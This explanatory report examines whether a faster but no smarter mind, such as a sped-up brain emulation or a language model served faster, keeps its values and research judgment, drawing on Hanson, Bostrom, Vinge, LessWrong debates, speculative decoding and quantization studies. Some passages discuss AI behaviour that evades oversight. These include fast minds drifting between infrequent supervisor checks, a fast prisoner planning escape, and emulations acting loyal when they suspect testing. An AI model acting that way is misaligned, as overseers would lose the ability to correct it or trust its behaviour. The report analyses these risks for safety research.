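# Would a mind that runs faster, but is no smarter, keep its values and research judgment?

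## What changes when a mind runs faster

A mind runs faster when it takes the same steps of thought in less clock time. Nobody has done this to a human mind, and discussions of it usually start from an emulation (or upload), a computer model of one particular brain that would think and act as that person does. The model would run faster on a faster computer. The speed factor, k, is how many times faster the model runs than the original brain. Calendar time is what clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time is counted in the mind's own steps of thought and equals k times calendar time. It doesn't depend on how long a period feels, so an hour that drags in a waiting room is still one subjective hour, because the person's neurons fire at their usual rate.

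Some plans for making advanced AI safe rely on uploaded researchers to do the work at high speed. These plans assume that the fast researcher still wants what the original wanted and is still good at research.

The assumption seems reasonable at first, since speed is only a hardware setting. Grace (2015) writes in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but around the same memory, since it has no more brain to store. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book forecasting a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to stay roughly proportional to its speed up to about a million times the human rate. He calls an emulation at k = 1,000 a "kilo-em" and takes that to be the typical working speed. The figure is also convenient for examples.

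### Faster, but no smarter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human can do but faster, from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. He also describes a collective form, made of many smaller minds working together (all three are summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*). In a passage from the book quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The thesis is still the same one the person would have written at normal speed.

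The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, drew much the same distinction two decades earlier. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the interesting kind of superhumanity. Vinge asked whether a dog whose thoughts ran enormously fast would, after a thousand years of "doggy living", understand anything that a human can. At a millionfold speed-up those years would pass in under nine hours, but it is hard to believe that the dog would understand any more than other dogs do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses definitions that treat speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence.

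The distinction between a faster mind and a smarter one is less clear than it looks. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* points out that a patient enough person can carry out any computer program by hand, so perhaps a quality superintelligence is just a human sped up enormously. Another replies that the person would first have to work out which program to run. A monkey with an extremely fast computer still wouldn't know how to use it to get bananas. The reply seems right, though speed can make up for quality on some tasks. Anyone who can repeat an experiment many times will make fewer errors than someone who can run it once. A sped-up researcher would therefore have more chances to catch familiar kinds of mistakes, but would still miss those that the original could never have seen.

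### The invariance argument

There is a short argument that speed alone cannot touch a mind's values or judgment. Treat the mind as a program. At step n it is in a state s(n) and takes in an input i(n), and two fixed rules determine what follows:

s(n+1) = F(s(n), i(n))

output(n) = G(s(n), i(n))

The clock rate appears in neither rule. It only determines when each step happens. Step n happens at calendar time n × d / k, where d is the length of one step at normal speed and k is the speedup. If a slow copy and a fast copy start in the same state and receive the same inputs in the same order, including any random numbers the program uses, they will be in the same state after one step, and therefore after two, and so on for the whole run. The fast copy makes the same decisions as the slow copy, only earlier. If values and judgment lie in the states, rules and outputs, they match at every step.

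The argument requires the mind to be a program. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a perfect upload as one in which a computational element duplicates the input and output behaviour of each neuron, and of any other part of the brain that matters. He grants that such an upload is impossible if some part of thinking works in a way no computer can simulate, but he assumes that it is possible. *Everything and More*, a paper on the prospects of brain emulation, also presents it as a hypothesis that such a copy would reproduce the original's psychology.

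A real emulation might also copy the brain only roughly. The resulting errors would come from the copying, not the speed, since a rough copy makes the same errors per subjective year at any speedup k. Every part of the model has to speed up together, including the simulated hormones and body clock. If the neurons ran a thousand times faster while the body clock kept calendar time, the emulation would be a different program.

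The argument is valid if those assumptions hold. But the assumption that a faster mind gets "the same inputs in the same order" is a problem, because the outside world does not speed up too.

Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup in front of a mind running at k = 10,000. He writes that the cup would take several hours to reach the carpet, long enough for the mind to order a replacement and read a couple of papers. A one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, which is closer to an hour and a quarter at that speed. The original brain would see the cup fall for half a second and then hear the crash. The fast copy receives a long run of nearly identical images, and by the time of the crash it has thought about many other things. Its inputs have differed from the original's almost from the start, so the argument no longer establishes what its outputs will be.

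One way to restore the premise is to put the mind in simulated surroundings that run at its own speed. The invariance argument then applies again, but it shows only that the fast mind behaves as the original would have behaved in those surroundings over the same amount of subjective time. At k = 1,000, a calendar day in a virtual office corresponds to the original person spending 2.7 years in that office.

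This is also why studies of ordinary people can be relevant. If the argument holds, someone who goes through a similar sequence of inputs at normal speed is a slow-motion model of the fast mind. Applying those studies requires knowing how the fast mind's inputs differ from an ordinary person's, and at k = 1,000 they differ a great deal.

### Four effects at a thousandfold speed-up

A faster mind experiences more subjective time per calendar year. At 1,000 times human speed, it experiences 2.7 years in a day and 82 years in a month. A three-month research project would take it about 250 subjective years, longer than any human career.

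We can only guess what happens to a mind over such a stretch. Hanson expects brains to grow inflexible, like other complex systems that adapt to particular surroundings, so that after a few subjective centuries emulations can no longer compete with younger ones. At k = 1,000, three subjective centuries take less than four months of outside time. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. He also thought that a mind running a million times faster would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Those weeks would be tens of thousands of subjective years, so by his own figures the mind would become repetitive long before it burned out. Vinge gives no mechanism for either figure, and both are best read as a novelist's hunches about a real problem.

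To a faster mind, feedback from the world seems slower by the same factor. At a thousandfold speedup, a one-week experiment takes 19 subjective years. Several commenters under *Superintelligence 5* list things that faster thinking cannot speed up, including components that need months of testing before they can be trusted, drug trials that follow patients for years, and astronomical events that happen once a decade. Computers outside the emulation do not speed up either, so the researcher waits six subjective weeks for a program that runs for an hour. Hanson calculates that an emulation at this speed, a kilo-em, would need a body about a millimetre tall for its limbs to respond at a natural pace.

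Waiting limits how much time a faster mind saves. If a project needs T of thinking, in subjective time, and W of waiting, in calendar time, a mind running k times faster finishes it in T/k + W of calendar time. At normal speed, a week of thought followed by a week-long experiment takes two weeks. At k = 1,000, the thought takes ten minutes but the experiment still takes a week, so the project finishes only about twice as fast.

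Whoever runs the computer decides what the researcher does during the wait. Hanson notes that emulations could change speed temporarily. As a precaution, the operator could let the mind think for a week of its own time and then pause it until the results arrive, which would not delay the work. But people who pay for a fast mind presumably want a lot of thinking from it, so they have good reason to keep it running. It would then theorise for 19 years between one piece of evidence and the next, where the original would have had a week.

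A faster mind would also be separated from people who run at normal speed. If a colleague takes two seconds to reply to a question, the emulation waits 33 minutes. If the colleague replies twelve hours later, the emulation waits sixteen months. Distance also delays conversation between two fast minds. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems could meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of each other, because a signal takes a tenth of a subjective second to cover that distance and return. The round trip to the far side of the Earth would take over two subjective minutes. Hanson therefore expects cities to divide into districts by speed, with faster minds having higher status, which suggests that fast minds would mostly have each other for company.

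Separation also affects supervision, because a manager who checks once a day on a mind running a thousand times faster finds it 2.7 years older each time. Vinge argued against keeping a fast mind locked up on similar grounds, since a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards has years to plan an escape. A Gizmodo article on the ethics of emulation discusses "time-rate rights", or whether an emulated person has a right to live in real time.

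Loss of rest is different, because speed does not cause it. A faithful emulation would need as much sleep as its original did, but eight hours of sleep would take only 29 seconds of calendar time. A designer might still want to abolish sleep, because it occupies a third of the computer's time whatever the value of k, and without it the same machine could do 50% more work. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a way to avoid fatigue altogether. Human output varies a lot with fatigue, distraction and boredom, so one could save the mind at its best moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done, before it tires. If a designer instead edits the need for sleep out of the model, F and G are no longer the original rules,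 and the invariance argument no longer applies.

### What it would mean to keep values and judgment

Suppose a 35-year-old researcher goes into the machine, runs for one calendar week without a pause, and comes out subjectively 54, caring about somewhat different things. The speed-up has preserved their values by the invariance argument's standard, provided the original would have changed in the same way over the same 19 years. But it may well have failed by the standard of the employer, who handed over a problem last Monday and wants the same person back. Most claims that speed "leaves values intact" start with the employer's standard and then switch to the first one, which is easier to meet.

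Value drift is any change over time in what a mind cares about. Some drift is endorsed, meaning that the earlier self would have approved of the change had it understood it, and few people would want to prevent drift of that kind. A chemist who learns that her solvent is poisoning a river, and comes to care about the river, has probably changed in a way her younger self would accept. If after ten years of office rivalry she cares mainly about beating the laboratory next door, her younger self would be dismayed. Asking the older chemist whether she is content with how she has turned out does not show whether the change was endorsed, because she will judge by the values she has now.

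How far a mind's values drift depends on how small changes add up. Suppose values shift by a small fixed amount each subjective year. If the shifts all go in one direction, the total after a calendar year at k = 1,000 is 1,000 times the yearly amount. If they go in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of time, reaching about 32 times the yearly amount. If minds become less flexible, as Hanson expects, the drift may level off. Nobody knows which pattern would hold, and we have observed people only over a human lifetime, which a mind at this speed would pass in about a month.

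Emulations at least allow a test that is impossible with people. Hanson estimates that they could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, or about three times per second of calendar time at k = 1,000. Researchers could therefore wake the archived 35-year-old and ask for its opinion of the 54-year-old. The condition "had it understood" is hard to meet, because the younger self needs someone to explain 19 years of thought, and only the older self can. The younger self might then agree because the older self is very persuasive, not because it understands.

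Shulman proposes checking values more directly, through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations, and inspection of the emulation's software. Hanson objects, in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, that this treats values like a small file that can be read separately from the rest of the mind. In a large mind, values may be mixed in with everything else, and finding out that they have diverged may take a lot of resources. Staged situations have another weakness. Hanson expects emulations in unusual circumstances to suspect that they are in a simulation and to act especially loyal as a result, so such a test would measure how they behave when they think someone is watching.

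Shulman proposes to counter drift with resets, in which each copy works for a short time and then a fresh copy from the same saved state replaces it. This would keep values fixed, but it would also discard whatever the copy had learned, and Hanson replies that a workforce of short-lived copies would innovate much less. Shulman does allow for saving a new state once a copy has acquired the information a task requires, but that state would also preserve any drift that had occurred by then.

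That trade-off matters for research judgment, which is skill at choosing problems, weighing evidence, noticing one's own errors and dropping failing approaches. This skill is distinct from intelligence, and a researcher can lose much of it while still scoring as well as ever on a reasoning test. Each part can be measured, at least roughly. Evaluators can check whether the problems a researcher chose were worth the effort, though this may take years. Forecasts are easier to score, since about four in five of the results that a well-calibrated researcher calls 80 per cent likely should come true. Evaluators can also plant errors in a researcher's notes and count how many the researcher finds. They can measure how long the researcher takes to abandon an approach after the first clear contrary result. For a fast mind, this delay has to be measured in subjective time, because one calendar afternoon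 could be most of a year to that mind.

Values and judgment can also fail separately. A mind might still care about the truth but lose the ability to drop a bad idea, or it might remain an excellent researcher but pursue a goal its earlier self never wanted. The existing evidence comes from people and language models, and most of it concerns one or two of the effects at a time.

| Evidence | What it tests |
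|---|---|
| Language models running at higher serving speeds | The invariance argument itself |
| People deciding under time pressure | Less thought per decision, which a speed-up does not impose unless operators ration the steps |
| Sleep loss | Loss of rest |
| Many decisions in a row | Loss of rest, in the form of long work without breaks |
| Sealed crews, Antarctic winters, solitary confinement | Separation from other people |
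| Values and scientific judgment over decades | More subjective time |
| AI agents that hold one goal through long runs | More subjective time, for values |
| AI agents that do research for days | More subjective time and slow feedback, for research judgment |

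## The proposal to run uploaded researchers faster

Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. People who worry that it is falling behind the rest of AI usually want to slow the rest down or make alignment researchers more productive. In a ten-minute talk in 2023, David Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, suggested uploading human minds as another option. He described what he thought was the first concrete plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

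*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a written discussion of that plan on the forum LessWrong. The participants are Dalrymple; Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation; Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and a host who posts as jacobjacob. The host explains that the purpose of uploading would be to keep alignment researchers as they are and "simply" (the host's quotation marks) run them faster.

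The host compares this proposal with OpenAI's Superalignment project, which at the time aimed to use AI to build an automated alignment researcher. Either approach would get far more research done per calendar year. The host thinks the upload might come with "a better alignment guarantee" than a language model, because it began as a human.

### Why trust a copy of a person?

Sandberg's reason is that human minds are familiar. We know roughly how they work, or at least what it looks like when one has gone badly wrong, and even their failures are "human, all too human". Thiergart adds that an emulation would share the brain's structure, and that billions of living people show how systems with that structure behave.

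Dalrymple's reason is that a network trained to imitate a person's words, or even the firing of their neurons, learns only from examples. In a situation unlike those examples, it may do something the person never would. An emulation that reproduces the brain's parts would respond to a new situation through the same mechanisms as the person's brain.

All of this concerns copying, so it gives good reason to expect the upload to start with the person's values, but weaker reason to expect it to keep them to the end. None of the living people Thiergart discusses has worked on one problem for 200 years. Sandberg's warning signs help only if a supervisor sees them in time, which is hard when years pass for the upload between daily checks.

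A copy is also no better than its original. One commenter doubts that the volunteers would be safe choices. Because the scan would destroy their brains, the commenter expects many of them to be "deeply atypical" or even fanatics. The host replies that sane people have always taken terrible risks for things they cared about, and mentions the 31 climbers who died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top. That seems a fair answer about courage, but it leaves open which volunteers could be trusted with a century of unsupervised work.

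The scanning alone would cost billions of dollars. Dalrymple's method expands the brain tissue elevenfold in each direction so that light microscopes can resolve its details, which turns 1.4 litres of brain into almost two cubic metres. Imaging that volume in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. Using X-rays from particle accelerators might cost $3 billion, but would work only if researchers can tell from a neuron's shape which proteins are in its membrane.

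Running emulated researchers faster takes more computing power. A later commenter estimates that all the world's computers at the time could have run fewer than 10,000 of them at normal speed, even with a fairly simple model of each neuron. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, the same computers could have run fewer than ten at k = 1,000. With more detailed models, they could have run at most one researcher, at normal speed. Computing power has grown since, but a given amount of it still runs fewer researchers at higher speeds.

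### A hundred years of the same researchers

One commenter doubts that faster alignment researchers "get you to victory". The commenter thinks uploading could still help, because it should also make it possible to increase the researchers' intelligence.

Another paper disagrees, arguing that if alignment is solvable at all, a community of ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work on it can probably solve it. If upgrading turns out to be necessary, the fast researchers could work out how to do that too.

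The first commenter guesses that after a hundred years the community "picks out a plausible-sounding non-solution and kills everyone". At k = 1,000, those hundred years would take 37 days of ordinary time.

The guess is that these researchers would fail for lack of research judgment. They would have plenty of time and presumably plenty of ideas, but they couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one that sounds right. Other readers asked whether the same thing would happen to the most careful tenth of researchers, or to a community made up entirely of copies of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. They also asked whether the community must build the AI when the hundred years are up. The thread contains no replies to these questions, so the objection remains a guess.

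The guess is right only if three conditions hold, though. The researchers must share a blind spot, or one of them would point out the flaw. No test they can run beforehand can expose it. And someone must act on the result, because if the community reported "we have not solved this", the world would lose only 37 days and some electricity. This last condition makes calibration matter more than brilliance, since a mediocre community that knows when it is stuck is much safer than an excellent one that doesn't.

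Filling the community with copies of one careful person would reduce carelessness but worsen the problem of shared blind spots, because every copy would start with the same ones.

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives the optimist's argument that if human labour would have been enough to solve the problem in principle, then a faster supply of equivalent labour is enough too. The talk is about AI systems that match human researchers, but the reasoning also applies to uploads. The inference is hard to dispute, but human labour includes more than thinking. A century of ordinary research includes a century of experiments, and of products that break in use and embarrass their makers. A century at k = 1,000 contains the same amount of thinking, but only five weeks of experiments and product use.

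In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably use it to build an aligned AI. He specifies that the book contains the simple ideas that "actually work robustly in practice". People would have found these by spending the hundred years testing ideas and discarding the ones that failed. The fast community would have to write the textbook with almost no opportunity to test ideas, so the remark supports the optimists' case less than it first seems to.

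How much that matters depends on the kind of research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks like normal science and which people are fairly good at evaluating, from conceptual research, where the main check is that "humans think about it". That is a comparatively weak check. The plausible non-solution is mostly a danger in conceptual research, and fast researchers would do a lot of it because it is the only kind they could do without waiting.

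The essayist Gwern considers a similar community in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. In the chamber, which comes from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, people live through a year while a day passes outside, a 365-fold speed-up. Nothing can get in or out until the year is over. Gwern expects researchers in the chamber to pursue ideas that lead nowhere, reinvent things that are standard in other fields, and make small mistakes that ruin their work. People seem to be worse at criticising their own ideas than other people's, so losing outside critics does a lot of harm. Bringing a group along helps only somewhat, because members of a group convince each other of mistaken ideas. Gwern thinks that academics who isolated themselves for a thousand years would almost certainly waste the time.

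But Gwern does not think this makes emulations unworkable. An emulation can stay connected to the internet, even if a page that loads in one second takes six minutes of its time at that speed. While it waits, it can do something else or slow itself down to normal speed. It also does not have to age.

These advantages are real, and they help a researcher who didn't bring a book they need, but they help less when the researcher is wrong. An outside reviewer who spends two calendar days on a draft returns it after five and a half subjective years at k = 1,000. By then the researchers have probably built several other pieces of work on the draft, and they will be reluctant to hear that it is wrong. The best remedy on Gwern's list is to slow down and wait for the reviewer, which gives up the speed.

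Steven Byrnes (2023) gives a reason for caution about upgrading the researchers, which the first commenter hoped to do, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a reply to the dialogue. He imagines an upload that nobody understands, a mass of numbers that runs as one smart and kind adult and breaks if anyone changes it. He calls that "a pretty great situation" for safety, since we could run many such people at high speed and let them take their time. He considers an upload that people understood well enough to improve far more dangerous, because someone could give it ten times as many cortical neurons or replace all of its drives with a wish to raise a share price.

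So the plan is safest when speed is the only thing anyone can change, but the researchers are then stuck with the judgment they started with. Whether thinking for longer can correct a mistaken premise is partly an experimental question, and studies of time pressure are relevant to it.

### Slower computers, more theory

Speeding up an emulation does not speed up the computers it uses. A collaborator of Sandberg's argued in an online discussion that this is encouraging. Plentiful computing power lets people build AI they do not understand, because they can try things on a large scale until something works. Researchers with a great deal of time to think but very little computing power would have to rely on theory, so the first AI they built would more likely be one they understood.

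At a speedup of k = 1,000, a 30-day training run would take 82 subjective years, so uploaded researchers would not start one just to see what happens.

A sensible reply to the argument was that slow computers might lead people to write large amounts of clever code by hand, which can be just as hard to understand as a trained network. The reply also pointed out that a researcher can have an excellent theory of how to build an AI without considering what goals the AI will have.

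Speeding up researchers but not their computers seems to both help and harm their research judgment. Because experiments feel slower to them, they have to choose their problems carefully and work out beforehand what a result would mean, which many laboratories could do more of. But quick experiments are also how researchers find out that they are wrong. Mathematicians can manage without them, since a sped-up mathematician can read a colleague's proof at full speed and find the gap. An alignment theorist can check a proof in the same way, but the proof will rest on assumptions about how some real system behaves, and somebody has to run the system to check those. On balance, slow computers probably harm judgment in this field, because they encourage the conceptual work in which a plausible non-solution is hardest to spot.

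### Would a fast emulation still care?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong post, states the dispute over values most fully. It argues that a fast emulation proves a more capable agent can share the goals of a less capable one, and suggests that this may be essentially the only example.

The evidence is introspective. The author says they would not exploit their own emulation, and believes that as the emulation they would not plot against the original, "even if I were running much faster". They add, half seriously, that they already practise this restraint by not squashing bugs. Both copies would want to protect the same family and friends and to know the answers to the same open problems in mathematics.

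The post's weaker claim is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original and, if it became the most powerful agent in the world, would protect that person and try to give them a good life. The author is confident of this. The stronger claim is that an emulation can act almost perfectly on the wishes its original had before the upload. The author thinks this is roughly true for some people but not others, depending partly on how much their wishes are about themselves. Someone who wants a theorem proved will be happy if the emulation proves it, but someone who wants to prove it personally may feel that a copy has taken their place.

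The research plan needs something close to the stronger claim, because an emulation might fondly remember the researcher it was copied from and still lose interest in the problem she sent it to solve.

One of the author's two concessions about speed is that somebody could break the bond between upload and original by running the upload 10,000 times faster than everything else "until it goes insane". The author adds, without further defense, that "basically competent schemes" would avoid this. By the invariance argument, speed alone should not drive an emulation insane if its surroundings keep pace with it. The danger the author describes would come from the upload being much faster than its surroundings, or from the number of years it lives through, which at that speed is about 27 per calendar day.

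Later in the same post, the author looks forward to running human minds faster and speeding up alignment research by perhaps 100 times. At k = 100, an emulation would wait more than three minutes for a colleague who takes two seconds to answer, and would experience a calendar year as a century. This speedup is much smaller than 10,000, but it is not obviously safe, and nobody knows at what point between the two the trouble would begin.

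The author also concedes that, without deliberate countermeasures, an emulation would probably drift from its original over time, until only the weaker claim holds, or perhaps neither. To prevent this, the emulation would have to keep studying the original so that it still understood what she wants.

This countermeasure weakens as the speed increases. Suppose the two of them talk for an hour every week. At k = 1,000, the emulation has one conversation every 19 subjective years, and each lasts six subjective weeks, most of which it spends waiting for the next word. It could talk without these delays to a saved copy of its younger self running at the same speed, but that copy would also drift unless somebody kept resetting it.

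A commenter under the post thinks that a fast copy would diverge quickly, because "the me from 10 years ago" had different values. At k = 1,000, the copy would live through ten years in less than four days. The commenter adds that the copy would also have a different life, in which conversations would bore it, though it would become very good at them.

The author replies that this may not be a bad thing, because people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter is not convinced, and estimates that about 70 per cent of that feeling of endorsement is a tautology, since we value what we now value. In the commenter's view, another 20 per cent is a habit of making our past decisions look consistent in hindsight, and the remaining 10 per cent is real agreement, in which the earlier self would have approved if asked. The numbers are plainly invented, but the tautology is the same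 difficulty as with the older chemist, and it applies directly to the author's answer, "past me endorses current me".

The commenter then bets that the author, at four or five, would have wanted the money spent on sweets and toys. The author recalls wanting to play with swords, and still wants to, but thinks childhood is the wrong comparison because minds are much more stable once they mature. The commenter agrees that they are more stable, but thinks that values still shift over decades and that people are poor at predicting what they will want in ten years. Researchers have measured both the shifts and the predictions, and this report covers those data with the other evidence on values over a lifetime.

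The author's last argument is that they feel protective towards the person they were 10 or 15 years ago, and can't imagine hating that earlier self enough to let it be killed. The commenter can easily imagine a self that would look horrifying after hundreds of years of drift.

The author and the commenter can both be right. The author asks whether the older mind would be kind to the younger one, while the commenter asks whether the younger mind would approve of the older one, which is the question that matters for a research programme. An old emulation could feel tenderly towards the researcher it used to be and still do things that would have appalled her.

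Another commenter again raises the problem of the original's character, describing a chief executive who was charming but seemed to place no moral value on other people. A perfect upload of him would have the same character. The author proposes uploading more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones can band together and enforce norms as they do now. That works only if they run about as fast as he does, because at ten times their speed he would have ten days to prepare for each day of theirs.

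### The memory dilemma

Dalrymple thinks the first uploads would be unable to learn or form memories. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, he writes that this would probably be true of minds produced by any uploading process he knows of. Such minds could hardly drift through learning. The dialogue compares them to the patient H.M., an American who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. H.M. could still learn new motor skills with practice, but an upload whose synapses never changed could not do even that.

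The limitation follows from how the plan simplifies the brain. Dalrymple reasons that because people react quickly and chemicals diffuse slowly, the processing behind thought must take place in electrical signals and at the synapses, where the distances are tiny. The scan can therefore leave out most of the brain's slow chemistry. A commenter objects that this holds for three-second reactions, but that most of the thinking we care about takes five minutes or more and may well depend on changes in the synapses.

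The host asks whether a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would still do well if they were uploaded at the door of the exam room without any ability to change their synapses. The host's intuition is that they would. The commenter accepts that they might get a decent score, because they did most of the learning in the months of practice beforehand, but says research is different. An upload of the physicist Edward Witten that could not build new knowledge on top of new knowledge would still know a great deal of string theory, the commenter writes, but it could not write groundbreaking new papers as Witten does.

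Byrnes also suspects that an idea is easier to use if you were thinking about it three hours ago than if you haven't thought about it since yesterday, and that an upload might need this effect to do good science. Brains do have processes on that timescale. When an animal tastes something new, molecular changes begin in its cortex within half an hour and fade over three to eight hours, which seems to be how it learns to avoid a food that made it sick much later. Experimenters who look only at the last few seconds of a neuron's history would miss these changes.

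Dalrymple is less sure that an upload without memory would be useless. He thinks such an upload could be enough if "factored cognition" works, meaning that people can split a hard problem into small pieces and give each to a worker who never sees the whole. He has "a lot of uncertainty" about that.

Suppose such an upload can sustain a train of thought for half an hour, which takes 1.8 seconds of calendar time at k = 1,000. A century of its work is then about 1.75 million half-hours, and the researcher begins each one with only notes to go on. The researcher's values are the same every time, but the notes change, and they now record the project's aims as well as its results. If the researcher writes down a bad assumption as an established fact in one half-hour, it won't remember in the next how doubtful the assumption looked. Dropping a failing approach would also be harder, because people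 give up on ideas partly out of being sick of them, and this researcher would come to the idea fresh every time.

This is much the same trade-off as with Shulman's short-lived copies, except that here the technology imposes it and nobody can choose a longer run. If engineers restored learning, the upload could work as a researcher again, but it could also drift. Slightly wrong learning rules would also change it in ways that the original would never have changed, and a speed-up would produce the results within days. Sandberg suggests comparing the causes of an upload's responses with those in a living brain, which sounds workable for short-term behaviour. But to check whether an upload's development over 30 years matched its original's, somebody would have to observe the original for 30 years.

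Byrnes doubts that anyone can get the slow processes right without first working out what they are for. He notes that researchers had still not reproduced all the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, despite abundant data about it.

Dalrymple wrote in the 2023 thread that he was no longer working on uploading, partly because even a complete upload would not save the world. In a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says he would happily be among the first few dozen people to upload, once a superintelligence has developed the nanotechnology for it. On that schedule, uploads would come too late to help with the problem they were meant to solve. He also says that handing alignment research to AI systems seems "within reach this year".

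## The same language model served at higher speed

Nobody can run an emulation faster yet, but companies already sell the same language model at two speeds. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, samples one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. A faster server runs the same steps in less time, and the speed factor k is its tokens per second divided by the slower server's.

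Serving the same language model at higher speed is the closest thing to a pure speed-up that anyone has run. The invariance argument should apply to it directly, because a language model is certainly a program, while a brain is only assumed to be one.

### Speculative decoding

One way to speed up a model is to buy faster chips. Another is speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced and which Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, developed independently at DeepMind. A large model often spends more of its time fetching weights from memory than calculating. Checking several tokens at once therefore takes it about as long as producing one. The method works as follows:

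1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, say five. The program records the probability q(x) that the draft model gave to each token x.
2. The large model reads all five guesses at once and computes its own probability p(x) at each position.
3. Working from left to right, the program accepts each guess with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it throws away the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1. If it accepts all five guesses, it draws a sixth token from the large model's own probabilities.

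The output follows p exactly, however bad the draft model is. A token x can come out in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the program accept it, which happens with probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

The program can also output x by rejecting a guess and drawing x as the replacement. The overall probability of a rejection, R, is 1 minus the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens. R is also the sum of the positive parts of p − q, so rescaling those parts to sum to 1 means dividing them by R. The program reaches this step with probability R, so R cancels, and the replacement contributes p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding the contribution from accepted guesses, min(p(x), q(x)), gives p(x).

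Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities p = (0.6, 0.4) and the draft model gives q = (0.8, 0.2). The draft model proposes A 80 per cent of the time, and the program keeps it three times in four (0.6/0.8), so A comes out 60 per cent of the time. The draft model proposes B 20 per cent of the time, and the program always keeps it. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the program rejects A and replaces it with B, because p − q is positive only for B. This brings B to 40 per cent.

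Each token has the same probability as at normal speed, given the text before it, so each whole answer does too. A model that would refuse some request 97 times in 100 at normal speed still does so at higher speed. Any single answer may differ because the faster program uses its random numbers differently, but if the operator has the model always pick its most likely token, the text is the same.

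In the example, the program keeps 80 per cent of the guesses. If that rate held at every position and the draft model required no computation, five guesses per round would produce an average of 3.7 tokens for each run of the large model, with about 1.6 times the arithmetic per token. In tests by Leviathan and colleagues, an 11-billion-parameter model translated English into German 2.6 to 3.4 times faster with a draft model less than a hundredth of its size. Chen and colleagues sped up Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

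### Speed-ups that change the model

Chen and colleagues say their method preserves the large model's probabilities "within hardware numerics". Computers round numbers, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the last digits. If two answers are almost tied, that can change which one the model gives.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study put 2,400 questions, such as whether an AI agent should call a tool, to two models that pick an answer from a fixed list. It also tested quantization, a common way to speed up a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, which also changes the model. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that going from 16 bits to 8 can cut the response time by half, and going to 4 bits can cut it to a quarter.

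| What changed | Answers changed, 9-billion-parameter model | Answers changed, 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server with the same settings | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Different serving software, same 16-bit numbers | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| 8-bit numbers | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit numbers | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The high counts of changed answers after restarts came from 4-bit versions. One serving program repeated every answer exactly after a restart, so this noise is avoidable and unrelated to speed itself. Switching to the 4-bit versions changed up to 6 per cent of the answers, well above the noise.

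Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy scores. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the bigger model gave a different answer from the original on 1,000. Of those answers, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right, so the score fell by only six questions. A test of whether a sped-up mind is "as good as before" could easily miss such changes.

The changes were also concentrated in questions where the original model was unsure. In the smaller model, the top answer had a probability below 0.7 on 16 per cent of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86 per cent of the changes in one 4-bit version. Much of research judgment consists of close calls, such as whether to spend another month on an approach that is going badly, and an approximate speed-up would probably affect those decisions first.

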